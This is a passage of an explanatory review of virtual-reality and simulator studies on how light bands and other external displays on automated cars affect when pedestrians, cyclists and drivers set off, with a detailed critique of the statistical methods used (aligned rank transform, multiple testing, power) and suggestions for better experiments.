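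Waiting for the signal could also explain why drivers went sooner with the same band. A driver at the deadlocked junction has no obvious right to go. Without a display, she sees a stationary car signalling left and can't tell whether it is waiting for her, for the car on her right or for nothing in particular. Even a late signal can get her moving sooner, because she would otherwise still be waiting. Waiting for the signal is more likely to delay a cyclist who would have kept rolling.

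The drivers' result is a little surprising, because some participants in Colley, Fabian and Rukzio's 2022 experiment were confused by an automated car that signalled a left turn and announced that it was yielding. The automated car in the 2026 scene did both as well. Any confusion this caused was evidently too small to cancel out the benefit, at least on average.

### The pedestrians' times don't add up

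Pedestrians' recorded entry times are hard to reconcile with the scene they were in, although the lack of an effect on pedestrians looks like the simplest result.

Colley and colleagues report that pedestrians entered the street after an average of 14.37 seconds without distraction (SD 9.02), 13.40 seconds with visual noise (SD 9.02) and 18.08 seconds with interference (SD 6.95). But the first automated car to give way did so only after 18 seconds, and it then needed time to arrive and stop. By these figures, the average pedestrian in the first two conditions entered the street several seconds before any car yielded.

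Few pedestrians are likely to have crossed earlier through a gap in the traffic. Someone who enters after 5 seconds and walks straight across a two-lane road would finish after 10 or 12 seconds. The pedestrian runs lasted 28.29 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.42, so very few can have ended that soon.

The time between entering the street and the end of the run is also too long. The three averages work out at about 15.3 seconds, which leaves 13 seconds after entry. But participants had about 7 metres to walk in, which takes 5 seconds at an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second.

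The spreads also support this. Taken together, the entry times have a standard deviation of about 8.6 seconds, two and a half times that of the total durations. This is possible only if people who entered early generally took much longer afterwards, as if they had entered the street and stood still.

One explanation is that the software recorded some entries before people began to cross. A participant might have stepped up to the kerb, or leaned out to look past the traffic, and crossed the line between the two zones while still waiting. A mixture of false and real entries could produce figures like these. For example, if a third of the runs had a false entry after 1 second and the rest had a real one after 20 seconds, the average would be 13.7 seconds and the standard deviation 9.0, close to the published values for the scenes without distraction and with visual noise. Counting back from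 the end of the run also gives a plausible time for the real crossings. If people needed 5 to 7 seconds to walk across, they set off after about 21 to 23 seconds, shortly after a car would have stopped for them.

People may instead have crossed the near lane through a gap and then waited in the middle of the road because the cars in the far lane did not stop. This would also explain the early entries and late finishes, and people would really have entered the road early. But many participants would have had to stand between two lanes of moving cars, which seems less likely than a badly placed line.

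Either way, these early entries would hide any response to the band. If the display made people cross one second sooner but a third of the recorded entries were false, the measured difference would shrink to two-thirds of a second, which would be hard to detect in a spread of 9 seconds. The entry times are therefore weak evidence that pedestrians ignored the display.

Total duration is a better measure, because it does not depend on the line at the kerb and varies much less. The display had no significant effect on it either, so a large benefit is unlikely. A small benefit could still have been missed, since a pedestrian who decided sooner that the near car was waiting might then have had to wait for a gap in the far lane. Pedestrians did set off earlier with a display in another virtual-reality experiment, *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication*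 (Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues, 2023).

Colley and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so other researchers can look for false entries. They could start with the runs that record a pedestrian entering the street within the first few seconds, and check whether that person kept walking.

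## How much can timing tests on forty people show?

The display shifted drivers' and cyclists' average entry times by little more than a second, while individual times had standard deviations of 5 to 6.5 seconds. Differences between cautious and hasty people would normally hide a shift that small. The study could detect it with forty people only because each person took part both with and without the display.

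### The same people in every condition

In a within-subjects design, researchers compare each person's times with and without the display. Suppose one driver enters a junction after 10 seconds without it and 9 seconds with it, and another after 20 and 19. Both enter one second sooner with the display, and the comparison uses only that difference, not the 10 seconds between the drivers.

Colley and colleagues chose the design partly because separate groups would have required an impractical number of participants. With forty different people in each of the 18 conditions, they would have needed 720 participants, and the results would still have been less precise.

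The drawback of testing each person both with and without a display is that they have had practice by the second run. Suppose a driver enters after 15 seconds without the display and 14 with it, and practice takes 2 seconds off the second run. If everyone starts without the display, the second run takes 12 seconds and the display seems to save 3 seconds instead of 1. If half the drivers start with the display, practice helps both conditions equally and the average saving is 1 second.

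Balancing the order fails when people learn more from one order than from the other, which researchers call asymmetric carry-over. For example, a light band might draw drivers' attention to where the car stops. Drivers who start with it might then save 3 seconds on their second run, while those who start without it save only 1. Both conditions would average 13.5 seconds, so the results would not show the display's real benefit.

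Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only first runs, which no earlier run can have influenced. In a study of this size, that would leave about seven people per role with the display and seven without, far too few to detect a one-second difference. Forty is also not a multiple of the 6 orders of the roles or of the 18 orders in a Latin square, so some orders must have occurred more often than others, though this can't have mattered much.

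### Why a few times are very long

Nobody can enter a junction before reaching it, but a person can hesitate for any length of time. Times therefore tend to bunch near the lower end, with a long tail of slow ones. Statisticians often describe such data with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

The spread of response times also usually grows with their average. Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, cite an analysis of nine experiments in which the standard deviation of response times rose in proportion to the mean. Making a task harder therefore tends to add more seconds to slow people's times than to fast people's.

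Ordinary analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the differences between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain. It assumes this leftover variation follows a bell curve and is equally large in every condition. One very slow person can inflate both an average and the leftover variation, which often hides a real effect.

Colley and colleagues used the aligned rank transform (ART) because "all data were nonparametric". Tsandilas and Casiez object to this common phrase, since "nonparametric" describes statistical methods, not data. They also argue that failing a normality test is a poor reason to switch methods, because what matters is how far the data depart from the bell curve.

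### The aligned rank transform, step by step

Ranks limit the influence of slow people, because the slowest of 12 times gets rank 12 whether it is 13 seconds or 60. But simply ranking the times produces too many false interaction effects in experiments with several factors, according to *ARTool*, Wobbrock, Elkin and colleagues' web page for the software that Colley and colleagues used. ART is meant to prevent this by removing every effect except the one under test before ranking the times.

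In the invented table below, three people cross a quiet street and a busy one, with and without a display. The researcher wants to test the display's effect.

| Condition | Times (s) | Mean | Residuals | Aligned times | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no display | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, −1, 0 | 4, 5.5, 7.5 |
| Quiet, display | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 7.5, 9.5, 11 |
| Busy, no display | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | −2, 0, 2 | −3, −1, 1 | 2.5, 5.5, 9.5 |
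| Busy, display | 8, 10, 24 | 14 | −6, −4, 10 | −5, −3, 11 | 1, 2.5, 12 |

The researcher first subtracts each condition's mean from the times in that condition, which leaves the residuals. Next she estimates the effect of the display. The six times without it average 7.5 seconds, the six with it average 9.5, and all twelve average 8.5, so the estimated effect is −1 second without the display and +1 second with it. She adds the matching effect to each residual to get the aligned times, which no longer contain the difference between quiet and busy streets.

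She then ranks all twelve aligned times from lowest to highest, giving tied values the average of their ranks. She runs an ANOVA on the ranks and reads only the result for the display. She has to align and rank the original times again to test the effect of the street, and once more to test the interaction between street and display.

The table also shows how one slow crossing can distort the ranks. In the quiet street, the times with and without the display are identical, but their ranks differ because of the 24-second crossing in the busy street. Compared with a 12-second crossing, it raises the average with the display by 2 seconds, and the alignment spreads that difference over all the other times, including those in the quiet street. The average rank is 5.75 without the display and 7.25 with it. If the researcher had ranked the original times, the averages would have been almost equal,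 at 6.42 and 6.58.

### How often does it go wrong?

Tsandilas and Casiez tested ART on simulated data, where they knew which effects were real. In one example, 12 imaginary people performed tasks at four levels of difficulty with three techniques. Difficulty had a large effect on their times and technique had none, but ART gave p = .00062 for technique. An ANOVA on the logarithms of the times gave p = .18, and even an ANOVA on the raw times gave p = .10.

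A single example could be due to chance, so they generated 5,000 data sets for each combination of settings. A test with a threshold of .05 should find an effect in about 5% of data sets that contain none. With skewed data, ART's false-positive rate rose as the effect of the other factor grew, approaching 100% at the largest effect they tried. On their log-normal scale, that effect multiplies a typical time by about 3,000. Interference in the street scenes lengthened pedestrians' average entry time by about a third at most, so the highest rates have little relevance to crossing experiments.

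Other results are more relevant to crossing studies. ART also produced too many false positives when the spread differed between conditions, in some designs even when the data were normally distributed. Tsandilas and Casiez simulated missing data by removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the values at random from normally distributed data, and ART's false positives for main effects increased. Crossing studies lose data whenever a participant never crosses.

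ART did worst with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pedestrian crossed at all. In a simulated experiment with 22 people and three factors, it found non-existent effects in 20% to 23% of data sets when the outcome occurred 46% of the time, and in 69% to 78% when the outcome occurred 6% of the time. Ordinary ANOVA did so in 4% to 6% of data sets in both cases. A researcher who used ART to compare how often people collided with a car could therefore easily find a difference that doesn't exist.

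An earlier simulation study, Lüpsen's *The Lognormal Distribution and Nonparametric Anovas* (2016), suggests that moderate skew alone does limited harm. It simulated experiments with different people in each condition. When spreads were equal, ART's false-positive rate stayed within acceptable limits unless the data were strongly skewed, in which case it usually reached 8% to 11%.

Unequal spreads were worse, and they affected every rank-based method Lüpsen tried. When the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in some conditions was twice that in others, the false-positive rate rose with the number of participants to between about 10% and 27%, depending on the skew. The simulated conditions had equal averages but differently shaped distributions, and shape affects ranks too.

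### The case for ART

ART's developers, Elkin, Higgins and colleagues, also ran simulations. Their 2021 paper, *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests*, used 72,000 generated data sets to test ART-C, an extension that compares particular pairs of conditions. For example, a researcher might compare times with a display in a busy street to times without one in a quiet street. Ordinary ART ranks are unsuitable for this because the alignment has removed part of the difference. ART-C joins the two factors into one with four levels, such as "busy with display", and aligns the times for that combined factor.

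Excluding one distribution with extreme outliers, ART-C produced false positives in 5.0% of tests, compared with 4.8% for ordinary t-tests. It also detected more of the real differences, an average of 60% compared with 46%. With log-normal data, ART-C detected 69% and t-tests detected 46%.

The two sets of simulations are consistent with each other. Elkin and colleagues measured false positives only in data where no factor had any effect, so no large effect could spill over into another test. Older validations did include such effects, but in those simulations each effect shifted everyone's time by the same number of seconds. Alignment works in that case because subtracting a mean removes the whole effect. It works less well if a busy street adds one second to a fast person's time and ten to a slow person's. Wobbrock and colleagues nonetheless state without this qualification that ART keeps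 false positives at an appropriate rate.

The critique matters less to the street experiment's main results than one might expect. Colley and colleagues found no significant effect of distraction on drivers' or cyclists' entry times, so distraction probably did little to distort the test of the display. The display's effects on the ratings were so strong that other statistical methods would probably find them too. When Tsandilas and Casiez reanalysed published experiments, the methods' results generally matched for the strongest effects and differed for the weaker ones.

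The cyclists' delay is more doubtful. The variance of their entry times was about 1.7 times as large with the display as without it, close to the ratio of 2 in Lüpsen's simulations. He simulated separate groups, so his error rates don't apply directly here. But the wider spread of times, rather than a general delay, could partly explain the low p-value.

The interaction effects on usability are doubtful too. Their p-values were .029 and .038, and the display had a very large main effect, which tends to make ART produce false interactions. Removing them would slightly strengthen Colley and colleagues' argument that people in all three roles liked the display about equally.

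### Follow-up comparisons

Distraction had three levels, so a significant result does not show which levels differ. Colley and colleagues then used Dunn's test, which ranks all the times together and compares the average rank in each pair of conditions. The test assumes that different people took part in each condition. If the same 40 people took part in all of them, the test counts stable differences between people as random noise, which a paired comparison would remove.

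This usually makes real differences harder to find. It may explain why the researchers found that distraction significantly affected four ratings, but no two levels of distraction differed significantly on any of them. Dunn's test can also find differences that aren't real, because it treats two runs by one person as coming from two people. ART-C, or paired comparisons with a correction, would have suited the design better. The display results aren't affected, because the display factor had only two levels and so needed no follow-up test.

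### Other ways to analyse the times

Tsandilas and Casiez recommend abandoning ART and trying models of the actual times first. For skewed times, the simplest is a mixed model of their logarithms. "Mixed" means that the model contains both effects common to everyone and differences between individuals:

log(time) = usual level + person + (display effect + person's own response) × display + noise

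Here, "display" is 1 when the car has one and 0 when it doesn't. A display effect of −0.08 would mean times about 8% shorter, since e^−0.08 is 0.92. The drivers' two averages have roughly this ratio. The term for each person's own response matters because some people may go sooner with a display and others later. Without it, the average effect can look more certain than it is.

Logarithms suit times whose shortest values are near zero. If a driver needs at least 8 seconds to reach the junction, the researcher should first subtract a fixed minimum or start the clock closer to the junction. Counting from standstill often gives negative times, which have no logarithm.

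When data fit no convenient model, Tsandilas and Casiez suggest the inverse normal transformation. The researcher ranks the original times without aligning them, then replaces each rank r among N times with Φ⁻¹((r − 0.5)/N), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. In the invented table, the 12-second crossing would become 1.15 and the 24-second one 1.73, so the slowest person would still rank last but no longer dominate the average.

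This ranking method kept false positives near 5% in most of the simulations. It did less well with interactions when both factors had large effects, and it can give wrong results when the spread differs between conditions. Any ranking also produces a result that is no longer in seconds, the unit a carmaker would want.

With only two display conditions, an even simpler check is to average each person's times with and without the display, subtract one average from the other, and test whether the 40 differences centre on zero. Unequal spreads between the conditions matter much less in this test because it uses only the differences. Colley and colleagues' published data would allow all of these analyses.

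### Eighteen chances to find something

Colley and colleagues measured entry time and total duration in each of three roles. They tested each measure in each role for effects of the display, distraction and the interaction between them, which makes 18 tests. If none of the effects were real, the expected number of false positives would be 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, and the chance of at least one would be about 60% if the tests were independent.

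Four of the 18 tests were significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all four. The significant effects were those of distraction on pedestrians' entry time, and of the display on drivers' entry time, drivers' total duration and cyclists' entry time. The two results for drivers are hardly separate evidence, because total duration includes entry time.

Holm's correction limits the risk of even one false positive in a set of tests. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with .05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Colley and colleagues applied the correction only to their follow-up comparisons. Applying it to the display's effect on entry time in the three roles gives the following result.

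| Role | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | .007 | .05/3 = .0167 | passes |
| Cyclists | .032 | .05/2 = .025 | fails |
| Pedestrians | not significant | none, because the procedure has stopped | fails |

The drivers' result passes, but the cyclists' does not. This depends on which tests are in the set. If the set contained all 18, the effect of distraction on pedestrians would pass first, and the drivers' p-value of .007 would then have to be below .05/17, or .0029, and would fail. Neither set is the only correct one, so researchers should choose the set before they see the data.

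### How large could the effects be?

A p-value doesn't show how many seconds a display saves. Colley and colleagues report intervals only for the share of variation that each factor explains, and all of those intervals extend to 100%. Readers can work out rough intervals in seconds from the paper's F values. When a factor has two levels, F is the square of t, which is the average difference divided by its standard error (the typical error in that difference).

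For drivers, F was 8.20, so t was 2.86. Dividing the difference of 1.26 seconds by 2.86 gives a standard error of 0.44 seconds. With 40 people, a 95% interval extends about 2.02 standard errors either way, so the display saved drivers between about 0.4 and 2.1 seconds. For cyclists, F was 4.97 and the difference was 1.40 seconds, which gives a standard error of 0.63 seconds and an interval from about 0.1 to 2.7 seconds of delay.

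These intervals are approximate because Colley and colleagues calculated F from aligned ranks, while the differences are in seconds. Even so, they leave the size of both effects uncertain. The reduction in drivers' entry time could be barely noticeable or as much as a seventh, and the cyclists' delay could be almost nothing.

The standard errors also determine how large an effect the study could reliably detect. For four out of five studies to detect an effect, the usual target, it must be about 2.9 standard errors in size, which is about 1.3 seconds for drivers and 1.8 for cyclists. The cyclists' measured delay was smaller than that, at 1.4 seconds. If the true delay were 1.4 seconds, an identical study would find it statistically significant only about 58% of the time.

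Low power also tends to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Among cyclists, a difference had to be about 1.3 seconds or more to be significant. If the true delay were 0.7 seconds, about one study in five would detect it, and those studies would report a delay nearly twice as long.

### "Not significant" for pedestrians

Colley and colleagues don't report an F value for the display's effect on pedestrians, so the standard error of that effect is unknown. But pedestrians' entry times varied more than those of drivers or cyclists. If the standard error grew in proportion, it was between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, and the study could reliably detect only effects of about 2 seconds or more. The display might therefore have saved pedestrians as much time as it saved drivers without producing a significant result.

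For total duration, which varied much less, the same calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect a change of about one second.

To show that a display makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide what difference would be too small to matter, say half a second, and then test whether the effect is reliably above −0.5 seconds and below +0.5 seconds. Both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits.

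Forty people were too few to rule out a one-second change in pedestrians' entry time, even if the measured difference had been zero. With a standard error of 0.7 seconds, the 90% interval would extend about 1.2 seconds either way, so it would include both a benefit and a delay of one second.

### Do the roles really differ?

The display's effect was statistically significant for drivers but not for pedestrians, which doesn't show that it works only for drivers. Suppose the display saved pedestrians 0.5 seconds, with a standard error of 0.8. The drivers' saving would be 0.76 seconds larger, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.9, so the true effect could easily be the same for both groups.

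Drivers' and cyclists' times moved in opposite directions, and the two effects differ by 2.66 seconds. If people's responses as drivers and as cyclists are unrelated, the standard error of this difference is about 0.77 seconds and the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 4.2 seconds. The same people took part in both roles, so their responses may be related, but the difference would remain significant however they were related.

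The evidence that the display affected drivers and cyclists differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that it delayed cyclists at all. Even if the cyclists' true delay were zero, drivers would still have benefited more. Colley and colleagues did not compare the effects on the two groups. Trip lengths differ between the roles, but each effect is a difference between two identical trips, so the effects are easier to compare than the times themselves. Comparing percentage changes is fairer still and gives a similar result, with drivers about 8% faster and cyclists about 7% slower.

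This comparison relies on the approximate standard errors and was chosen after the results were known to go in opposite directions. It also can't separate the effect of role from that of the scene, because drivers met a deadlock and cyclists had priority. A new experiment would have to test whether the difference is real and what causes it.

### A better experiment

The researchers should preregister the new experiment by publishing their plan before they collect data. The plan should specify one main measure, when timing starts, how to treat people who never cross, and which tests to group when correcting for multiple tests. It should also predict the direction of the effect, because a second finding that cyclists go later would be much more convincing if the researchers had predicted it. Colley and colleagues mention neither a preregistered plan nor a sample size calculation.

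The sample size should depend on the smallest effect worth knowing about. Judging by the standard errors above, researchers would need about 65 drivers, or about 130 cyclists, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-second change. Halving the effect quadruples the numbers, so detecting a half-second change would require about 260 drivers or 520 cyclists. The totals should also divide evenly by the number of orders.

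Several runs per condition would make each person's times more reliable, and a session is long enough to fit them in. The 18 runs took less than 8 minutes in total. Most of the other 67 minutes went to instructions, changing equipment and questionnaires. If people drove, cycled or walked through each condition four times and answered the questions only after the last run, they would spend about half an hour in traffic.

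Testing each driver several times helps most when the variation comes from chance differences between runs. Suppose half the variance in drivers' responses to the display comes from these chance differences and half from real differences between drivers. Four runs per driver instead of one would cut the first half to a quarter of its size. Forty drivers would then be enough to detect a change of 1.0 seconds instead of 1.3, the same gain as recruiting 24 more drivers. Extra runs can't reduce the variance from real differences between drivers, so they don't replace a larger sample.

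More runs would also give people more chances to learn where the car stops. The researchers could move the stopping point from run to run and include cars that don't yield, so that participants have to watch what each car does. A few practice runs would let most of the early learning happen before the timed runs, where it could affect the comparison.

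## Do pedestrians start earlier in other simulator studies?

In most other simulator experiments, pedestrians set off sooner when a yielding car had a display, by an average of half a second to almost two seconds. Colley and colleagues detected no such effect for pedestrians, but with forty participants they could easily have missed one of that size.

### Two experiments from 2026

In *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (Almeida, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), 41 people stood beside a virtual one-way street and watched two cars approach, a conventional one followed by an automated one. They pressed a button if and when they would cross between the cars, which were 2, 3 or 4 seconds apart. In half of the runs, a cyan light band on the automated car came on when the car was 35 metres from the participant. The researchers had told participants that a steady band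 meant the car would yield and a flashing band meant it would not. Each person completed 144 runs.

The clock started when the rear of the first car had passed. When the automated car yielded, people pressed the button 0.50 seconds sooner with the band than without it. Averaged over the four speeds tested, the difference was about 0.8 seconds with a 2-second gap, 0.5 with a 3-second gap and 0.2 with a 4-second gap. With the shortest gap, the automated car was so close that its band was already on when the clock started. With a 4-second gap at 50 km/h, the band came on about 1.5 seconds after the clock started. Many people had probably pressed the button by then, and the difference was only 0.06 seconds.

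*Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) tested 40 people in a harder situation at the German Aerospace Center. Participants stood at the edge of a shared space, an area where vehicles and pedestrians mix at low speed without marked crossings. One automated vehicle approached from the left and another from the right, each with two conventional cars behind it. To add a little urgency, the researchers told participants their train would leave in two minutes. Participants showed they were ready to cross by pressing a button and stepping forward.

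The vehicles had either no display or a cyan light band on all sides, which glowed steadily during automated driving and pulsed when the vehicle yielded. In other runs, simulated augmented-reality glasses showed participants a cyan strip on the road along the vehicle's planned path and a white line where it would stop. The glasses are not strictly an eHMI, because the signal isn't on the vehicle and only the wearer can see it. A fourth condition combined the band and the glasses. Before starting, participants watched videos explaining all the signals.

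From the start of the run, people took 13.92 seconds without a display, 12.69 with the light band, 11.46 with the glasses and 11.48 with both. The band saved 1.23 seconds and the glasses saved twice as much. Adding the band to the glasses saved no further time.

The vehicles started 60 metres away, and their reported speed and braking imply that they began to brake after about 7 seconds and stopped after almost 13. On average, people therefore set off about a second after the vehicles stopped when there was no display, roughly as they stopped with the band, and about a second before they stopped with the glasses. Even with the band, people watched more than five seconds of pulsing and braking before setting off, so they can't simply have obeyed the light.

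Wilbrink and Oehl analysed times only for runs in which both vehicles yielded, and excluded two people who had set off before the vehicles began to brake. The times therefore don't show what people do when one vehicle signals that it is yielding and the other drives on, which is probably the most dangerous case. Ratings of mental workload hint at what happens then. The band no longer reduced workload when only one vehicle yielded or neither did, but the glasses still did.

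### Four earlier experiments

Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, tested 38 people at a virtual crossroads, projected around them in a room where they could walk across the road. The automated car first stopped at the junction, which it had to do whether or not it was yielding. If it was yielding, it then crept towards the pedestrian's path for four seconds and stopped again. In half of these runs, a cyan band around the windscreen pulsed from the moment the car began to creep. The researchers did not explain the band to participants.

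With the band, people set off 7.21 seconds after the run began, compared with 7.81 seconds without it, a difference of 0.60 seconds. But the band made a significant difference only when there was no zebra crossing. If it had no effect at the zebra crossing, it must have made people start about 1.2 seconds earlier where there was no crossing. The zebra crossing had a much larger effect than the band, making people start 2.85 seconds earlier.

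Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, compared five versions of a car. Sixty people watched videos and pressed a key when they would cross. When the car yielded, they pressed the key 8.61 to 8.65 seconds after it appeared, whether it had a driver, no driver, a text label saying it was automated, or a label and a roof sensor. A moving pedestrian icon on the grille reduced this to 7.52 seconds, although the researchers did not explain the icon to participants. They analysed 1,444 runs as if each came from a different person, so their p-values are unreliable, but the icon's 1.1-second advantage over the other four versions is large.

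In *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior*, Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2019) tested two situations in which a car's motion is hard to interpret. In one, the car came from behind the pedestrian. In the other, it slowed for a bend before reaching her, so she couldn't tell whether it was slowing for her. The 32 participants wore a headset and walked into the road to pick up a banknote. The car had a blank display or one of three others: a grille that smiled, a green walking figure that changed to a raised yellow hand when the car was not stopping, or a robot in the windscreen that waved people across.

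The researchers did not explain these displays either. They measured the time from when the centre of the car came into view until the participant stepped onto the road. When the car stopped, participants stepped out sooner with all three displays, by between 0.94 seconds (the robot) and 1.85 seconds (the walking figure).

Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, explained the signals to 18 people and then ran three small experiments with all of them. In the first, one automated car drove past without yielding, and another stopped after 15 seconds. The display had no significant effect on how long people stayed on the pavement. The whole run took 17.89 seconds with the display and 20.62 without it, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = .046).

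Other pedestrians had a much clearer effect than the displays. When three simulated pedestrians walked straight into the road, participants left the pavement after 9.23 seconds on average, compared with 14.62 seconds when they were alone. In both cases, the average participant left before the second car was due to stop. The display condition included one message that should have held people back and another that should have encouraged them to go, so their effects on waiting time may have cancelled out.

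In the second experiment, a stationary car showed a five-second countdown to when it would drive off. The countdown had no significant effect on people's times, though the researchers had wondered whether it would make them rush across.

| Study | People | Display | Did researchers explain it? | Clock starts when | Change if the car yields | Change if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues | 41 | light band | yes | first car has passed | 0.50 s sooner | fewer people cross, same times |
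| Wilbrink and Oehl | 40 | light band | yes | run starts | 1.23 s sooner | no times analysed |
| Wilbrink and Oehl | same 40 | augmented-reality glasses | yes | run starts | 2.46 s sooner | no times analysed |
| Madigan and colleagues | 38 | light band | no | run starts | 0.60 s sooner, but no significant effect at a zebra crossing | display not used |
| Lyu and colleagues | 60 | moving icon | no | car appears | 1.1 s sooner | no significant change |
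| Holländer and colleagues | 32 | smile, walking figure or robot | no | car comes into view | 0.94 to 1.85 s sooner | nobody crosses, with or without a display |
| Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio | 18 | light band | yes | run starts | no significant change in time on the pavement (both messages in each run) | see previous column |

### Why some savings are larger

A display can save a pedestrian a lot of time only if she would otherwise have waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped. In the videos made by Lyu and colleagues, the car stopped 8 seconds after it appeared. People pressed the key about 0.6 seconds after the car stopped when there was no icon, and about 0.5 seconds before it stopped when there was one. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, 8% of people stepped out before the car had stopped when the display was blank, compared with 42% when it showed the walking figure.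 Almeida and colleagues found a smaller saving, but even without the band, between 85% and 97% of their participants pressed the button before the car stopped, depending on the car's speed and the gap.

This might also explain why Colley and colleagues found no benefit for pedestrians, if their light band came on only once the car had stopped.

Displays should save pedestrians more time when a car's approach is ambiguous, because people then have more reason to wait for it to stop. Holländer and colleagues found large savings, which fit this idea, but their detailed results and those of another study support it less clearly. Their walking figure shortened decision times by up to 35% when the car came from behind and by up to 25% when it slowed for the bend, although braking before a bend should be harder to interpret. In the experiment by Almeida and colleagues, the car braked twice as hard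 from 50 km/h as from 35, yet with a 2-second gap the band saved about 0.8 seconds at every speed. Speed and braking changed together in that experiment, so one may have hidden the effect of the other. None of these studies compared how ambiguous people found each approach with how much time they saved.

Studies that explained the signal in advance didn't consistently find larger savings either. Two of the three found that a light band saved 0.50 and 1.23 seconds, but several unexplained displays saved as much time or more. The unexplained displays with the largest savings showed a pedestrian, a symbol people already know from traffic lights. They were also more like instructions, so their savings may not carry over to a light band that signals the vehicle's intention.

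How much time a display saves seems to depend on whether people understand it, however they come to do so. In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, participants rated the walking figure 4.5 out of 5 for understandability and the robot 2.6. The walking figure saved the most time and the robot the least. Madigan and colleagues asked people afterwards whether the band had influenced them. The 18 who said yes had set off significantly sooner with the band than without it, while the band made no significant difference to the 19 who said no. Some people may have said yes only because they remembered crossing early. Of the 31 people interviewed, 10 had no idea what the band meant, even after seeing it in at least a dozen runs.

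These experiments show little about how a display's effect changes as people get used to it. Madigan and colleagues found that times fell from 7.78 seconds at the first encounter with each kind of run to 7.33 at the third. But these averages include runs without the display, so people may simply have become better at the task. Almeida and colleagues found no significant change over three blocks of 48 runs, but their participants had learned the signals and practised before the first block. To measure learning, researchers would have to compare how much time the display saves at a person's first encounter with how much it saves at later ones.

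A display can have little effect at a marked crossing because people already expect the car to give way. Twelve of the people Madigan and colleagues interviewed said the zebra crossing made them feel safer or more confident. Timing may also explain why the band had no significant effect there. It came on only after the car had stopped at the junction, and many people at the zebra crossing had started to cross by then. In runs where the car did not yield, which looked the same up to that point, 33% of crossings at the zebra began while the car was still slowing for the junction, compared with 11% where there was no zebra. A display that comes on earlier might therefore have some effect even at a marked crossing.

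All the experiments in the table mixed cars with and without displays, which could exaggerate the time saved. People who expect a signal may hesitate when a car doesn't give one, which would widen the difference between the two kinds of car even if displays made nobody faster than they were before displays existed. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, describes an experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021) that supports this. The 51 participants crossed earlier in front of cars with displays, but became more cautious about cars without them when only some cars had one. Researchers could check for this effect by timing people before they have seen any display. On real streets, where old and new cars will mix for years, the extra caution would be a drawback of the displays.

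### When the car is not going to stop

If a car is not going to yield, a display that makes people wait longer has worked. Suppose a pedestrian would have stepped out after 3 seconds, just in front of the car. A light on the car shows that it will not stop, so she lets it pass and goes after 7 seconds. She starts 4 seconds later and may have avoided being hit. Researchers should therefore analyse yielding and non-yielding cars separately. If a display makes people start one second earlier in front of cars that stop and one second later in front of cars that don't, it helps in both cases, but its average effect across equal numbers of each is zero.

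Almeida and colleagues had predicted that people would start sooner with either message, because both reduce uncertainty. The flashing band, which meant "not yielding", reduced the share of people who crossed in front of the automated car from 39% to 35%, averaged over all speeds and gaps. Earlier starts with this message would have been worrying if that share had risen. The reduction was larger where people could see the signal in time to use it. With a 3-second gap at 35 km/h, the band was already flashing when the first car had passed, and the share fell from 37% to 23%. With a 4-second gap, the band came on later and made almost no difference.

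According to the paper's abstract, participants "delayed crossings" when the band signalled that the car would not yield, but the measured times differed by only 0.01 seconds. Both can be true because the researchers timed only people who crossed between the cars. The average therefore leaves out everyone who heeded the warning and let the automated car pass, whereas survival analysis would have included them.

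A warning also can't delay people who would have let the car pass anyway. Lyu and colleagues tested a flashing car icon that meant "not yielding". People crossed after 7.34 seconds with the icon and about 7.50 without it, which was not a significant difference. Across all versions of the car, 92% of crossings came after it had passed, so few people were left for the icon to hold back. People rated the car's message clearer with the icon, at 7.4 out of 9 compared with about 5.8 without it. But slightly more people crossed in front of the car when it showed the icon. The researchers did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance. Some people may also have mistaken the icon for an invitation to cross.

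The light bands in these experiments could cause such mistakes. In Almeida and colleagues' experiment, a steady cyan band meant "yielding" and a flashing one meant "not yielding". In Wilbrink and Oehl's, a steady cyan band meant only that the vehicle was driving itself, and a pulsing one meant that it was yielding. A pedestrian who had learned Wilbrink and Oehl's code could mistake Almeida and colleagues' "not yielding" signal for a yielding one. Words avoid this problem, at least for people who can read them. The cars in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* show the instruction "WALK" or "DON'T WALK".

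People may also learn to ignore a warning they understand. In their third experiment, Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio had participants face an endless stream of automated cars, all signalling that they would not yield. The cars were at most 40 metres apart and travelling at 50 km/h, which left gaps of less than three seconds. But participants knew that the cars had emergency brakes, which would stop a car if somebody stepped out in front of it. In all 54 runs, a car had to make an emergency stop. The average time participants spent on the pavement fell from 25.07 seconds in the first run to 17.86 in the third.

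Every condition in the experiment included the signal, so it can't show whether the warning held people back at first. Participants also had no safe gap to wait for. Of the 18, 11 said they would wait in real traffic, but five said they would still step out, one of them because the car "would stop anyway".

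## What do other studies find for drivers and cyclists?

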